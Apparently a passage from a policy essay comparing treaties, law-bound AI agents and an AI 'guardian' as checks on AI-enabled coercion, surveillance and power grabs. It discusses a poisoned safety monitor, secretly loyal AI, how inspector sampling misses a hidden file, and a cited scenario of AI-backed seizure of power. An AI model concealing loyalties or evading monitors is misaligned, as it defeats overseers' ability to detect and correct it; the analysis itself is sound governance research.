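Suppose the state with the best AI tells Kenya to accept its trade terms or lose access to its models. It uses no force, and existing law probably allows the threat. The treaty's notice clause would give Kenya six months to find another supplier, but if no other supplier's models are nearly as good, Kenya will probably accept the terms.

The treaty might also promise Kenya a share of the income from AI. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that lagging states may distrust such promises, because the leader could go back on them once its advantage had grown. Suppose the leader owes other states 10% of its annual AI income, and they can punish default only by cutting off trade worth $100 billion a year to it. The leader does better to pay when its AI income is $500 billion and it owes $50 billion, but it does better to default once that income reaches $2 trillion and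 it owes $200 billion.

Maas and Olasunkanmi think agents could make these promises nearly irrevocable. The agents handling the payments would refuse to stop them, and the recipients would quickly notice a missed payment. This would be a good defence against a new president's impulse, but it would not restrain a government that was prepared to leave the treaty or replace its agents. The agents would also have no reason to refuse to deliver a lawful threat.

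Only an armed guardian could make the leading state back down. But that state would first have to let others build one, and it might agree only if the guardian's mandate protected its lead, which would make Kenya's weak position permanent.

### A community stops its members leaving

The leaders of a closed religious community use an AI system to read the messages of its 2,000 members. A young woman asks a cousin about a spare room in the city. The system alerts the leaders, who take her phone and identity papers.

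Under the earlier assumptions for a country of 10 million, this surveillance would take about an eighth of one chip's time, so no chip register or power meter would reveal it.

Under the treaty, the state must protect her, so nothing happens until a police officer or social worker hears about her and is willing to act. If the government sympathises with the leaders, she may never get help. Law-bound agents in government offices don't protect her either, because nobody gives them an order that they could refuse. A commercial model might refuse to spy on her, but the leaders could use an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention that a treaty could require states to deploy agents that police privately run ones. To find the leaders' system, those agents would have to search private computers everywhere, which would be a worse intrusion than the leaders' spying.

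The limited guardian would notice nothing. A more intrusive one could protect her that same evening, even if her government would not. This may be the best argument for having one. But it would have to read everyone's messages and distinguish her community from a monastery whose novices have agreed to let the abbot open their letters. If it judged badly, it would shut down ways of life that people had chosen.

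She mostly needs ordinary help: a phone the leaders cannot monitor, somewhere to stay, new papers and some money. A treaty could require states to provide this help, which would be useful even if nobody discovered the surveillance.

### The rules turn out to be unjust

Suppose the treaty caps each country's computing power according to population figures from decades ago. One country's population has doubled since then, and its cap is too low to run the AI its hospitals need.

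Under the treaty, the country asks the other parties to raise its limit, which takes a two-thirds vote. States that benefit from the old figures may vote against it. In the meantime, the country can run extra chips, and other governments can decide not to punish it. Weak enforcement, a defect in the other cases, is an advantage here because people often change unjust rules by breaking them. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. About a year later, a boycott and a court case ended segregation on the city's buses.

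Law-bound agents would leave less room for such disobedience, because the hospitals' own agents would refuse to use the extra chips. A human tribunal could reinterpret the cap, which Maas and Olasunkanmi see as a way to avoid tying agents to one text forever. They also warn that states may withdraw if a tribunal strays too far from what those states intended.

A guardian would switch off the extra chips. Only those who can edit the guardian could then correct the rule, and the states that gain from the cap might have enough votes to keep it.

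### The protections side by side

| | Treaty | Law-bound agents | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All five cases on paper, but companies and communities only through their governments | Mainly orders to government AI | Limited version: large computing sites. Armed version: potentially everything |
| Speed | Usually months or years | An immediate refusal, then a wait for the courts | Possibly seconds |
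| Reliability | Better for promises between rivals than for promises to a state's own citizens | Unproven, and one agent that complies may be enough | Unknown |
| Resistance to capture | Nobody can capture it all at once, but strong states can ignore it | Weak against whoever trains the agents | One target, and the most valuable one |
| Correction of error | Slow, but people can disobey meanwhile | Needs a new text, ruling or version of the agents | Depends on who can edit it, with little room to disobey |
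| Consent | States consent, sometimes without asking their people | Governments choose the agents | Strong states must agree, or somebody must impose it |
| Effect on value diversity | Leaves most communities alone, including some abusive ones | Spreads one reading of the rules through many offices | Could protect dissenters everywhere or impose one reading everywhere |
| What must already be true | Leading states want limits and can check some of them | Agents refuse reliably, and outsiders can tell which agents are running | The AI is trustworthy, and rivals have good reason to believe it |

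The evidence behind these columns is very uneven. The treaty column is based on decades of real agreements, though few resemble this one. For law-bound agents, researchers have tested models' legal skills and willingness to disobey, but those tests do not show how agents would behave while running a ministry for a president who was trying to corrupt them. The guardian column is based only on argument, because the guardian's speed, impartiality and ability to defeat an army all depend on AI that nobody has built.

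Some of the dangers already exist, and it would be odd to wait for a guardian before dealing with them. The religious community could do its spying with today's models, and the Fable 5 cutoff showed that a government can withdraw AI from foreigners overnight. Lamerton and Roger have shown that a crude secret loyalty is possible. Robots that can replace an army are still some way off.

### Combining them

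A treaty could set the guardian's mandate, so that developers would no longer write it alone and states could refuse to join. But the treaty may not restrain the guardian. If any strong state can overpower the guardian, that state can also defy it, and if all the strong states together cannot, the mandate holds only as long as the guardian obeys it. The design needs a check between these extremes, such as an off-switch that several institutions control by vote, as they would control amendments to the mandate. This would work only for the limited guardian, because an armed one could seize the switch.

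Another combination puts AI inspectors under human courts. The inspectors would read the search logs and training data that states will not show to foreigners, and judges would rule on the inspectors' reports. This eases the conflict between secrecy and inspection, but everyone would have to trust the inspectors. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research in which a very small amount of tampered training data corrupted a safety monitor, and the side effects were slight enough for testers to miss.

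Judges could check the inspectors by reading a random sample of the files they had cleared. If an inspector wrongly cleared 1% of files, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the inspector hid a single file among 100,000, the chance of sampling finding it would be 0.3%. Sampling would therefore expose a careless or widely corrupt inspector, but probably not one that concealed only the plan for a coup.

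Judges might also stop thinking for themselves. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that military commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. A judge with hundreds of reports to read and little time could do the same.

Several rival enforcers, perhaps one American, one Chinese and one run by other countries, would leave no single system to capture, but they would bring back the risks of war and collusion between guardians. Rivalry also restrains them only while they are roughly equal. If one pulls far ahead, it becomes the sole guardian, with a mandate that its owner wrote. Rivals are safer as monitors that can each raise an alarm but cannot use force alone.

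### Who controls the transition

The governments and companies able to build these protections are mostly the ones they must restrain. Forethought describes a 2030 scenario in which the US government gathers frontier AI development into one project under a single director. He uses obedient AI researchers to make the army's weapons secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director surrounds the White House with combat robots and declares himself head of state.

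A project to build a guardian could look much the same, with one team, the best available AI and great secrecy. Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless needed to reduce other risks. Sharing the project between rival states would make it harder for one director to capture, but each state would have a reason to keep a stronger system in reserve.

It would be safer to get each check working before anyone gains the power it limits. Legislatures could divide military command and require several suppliers now, while soldiers and officials can still refuse orders. Law-bound agents could start in offices where mistakes do little harm, with human staff alongside them until the agents had withstood serious attempts to corrupt them. Shared sensors and off-switches could follow once several states could shut them down together. An armed guardian should not be part of this plan,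 because people might never be able to reverse that step. But all this takes time, and a government that fears losing a race will want to skip parts of it.

Countries without leading AI will probably have the most influence early on. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that middle powers could open their markets only to agents that meet certain standards, which would add to the pressure from a suppliers' coalition. This leverage will shrink if the leading states come to depend less on foreign customers and parts, so the other countries should bargain before then.
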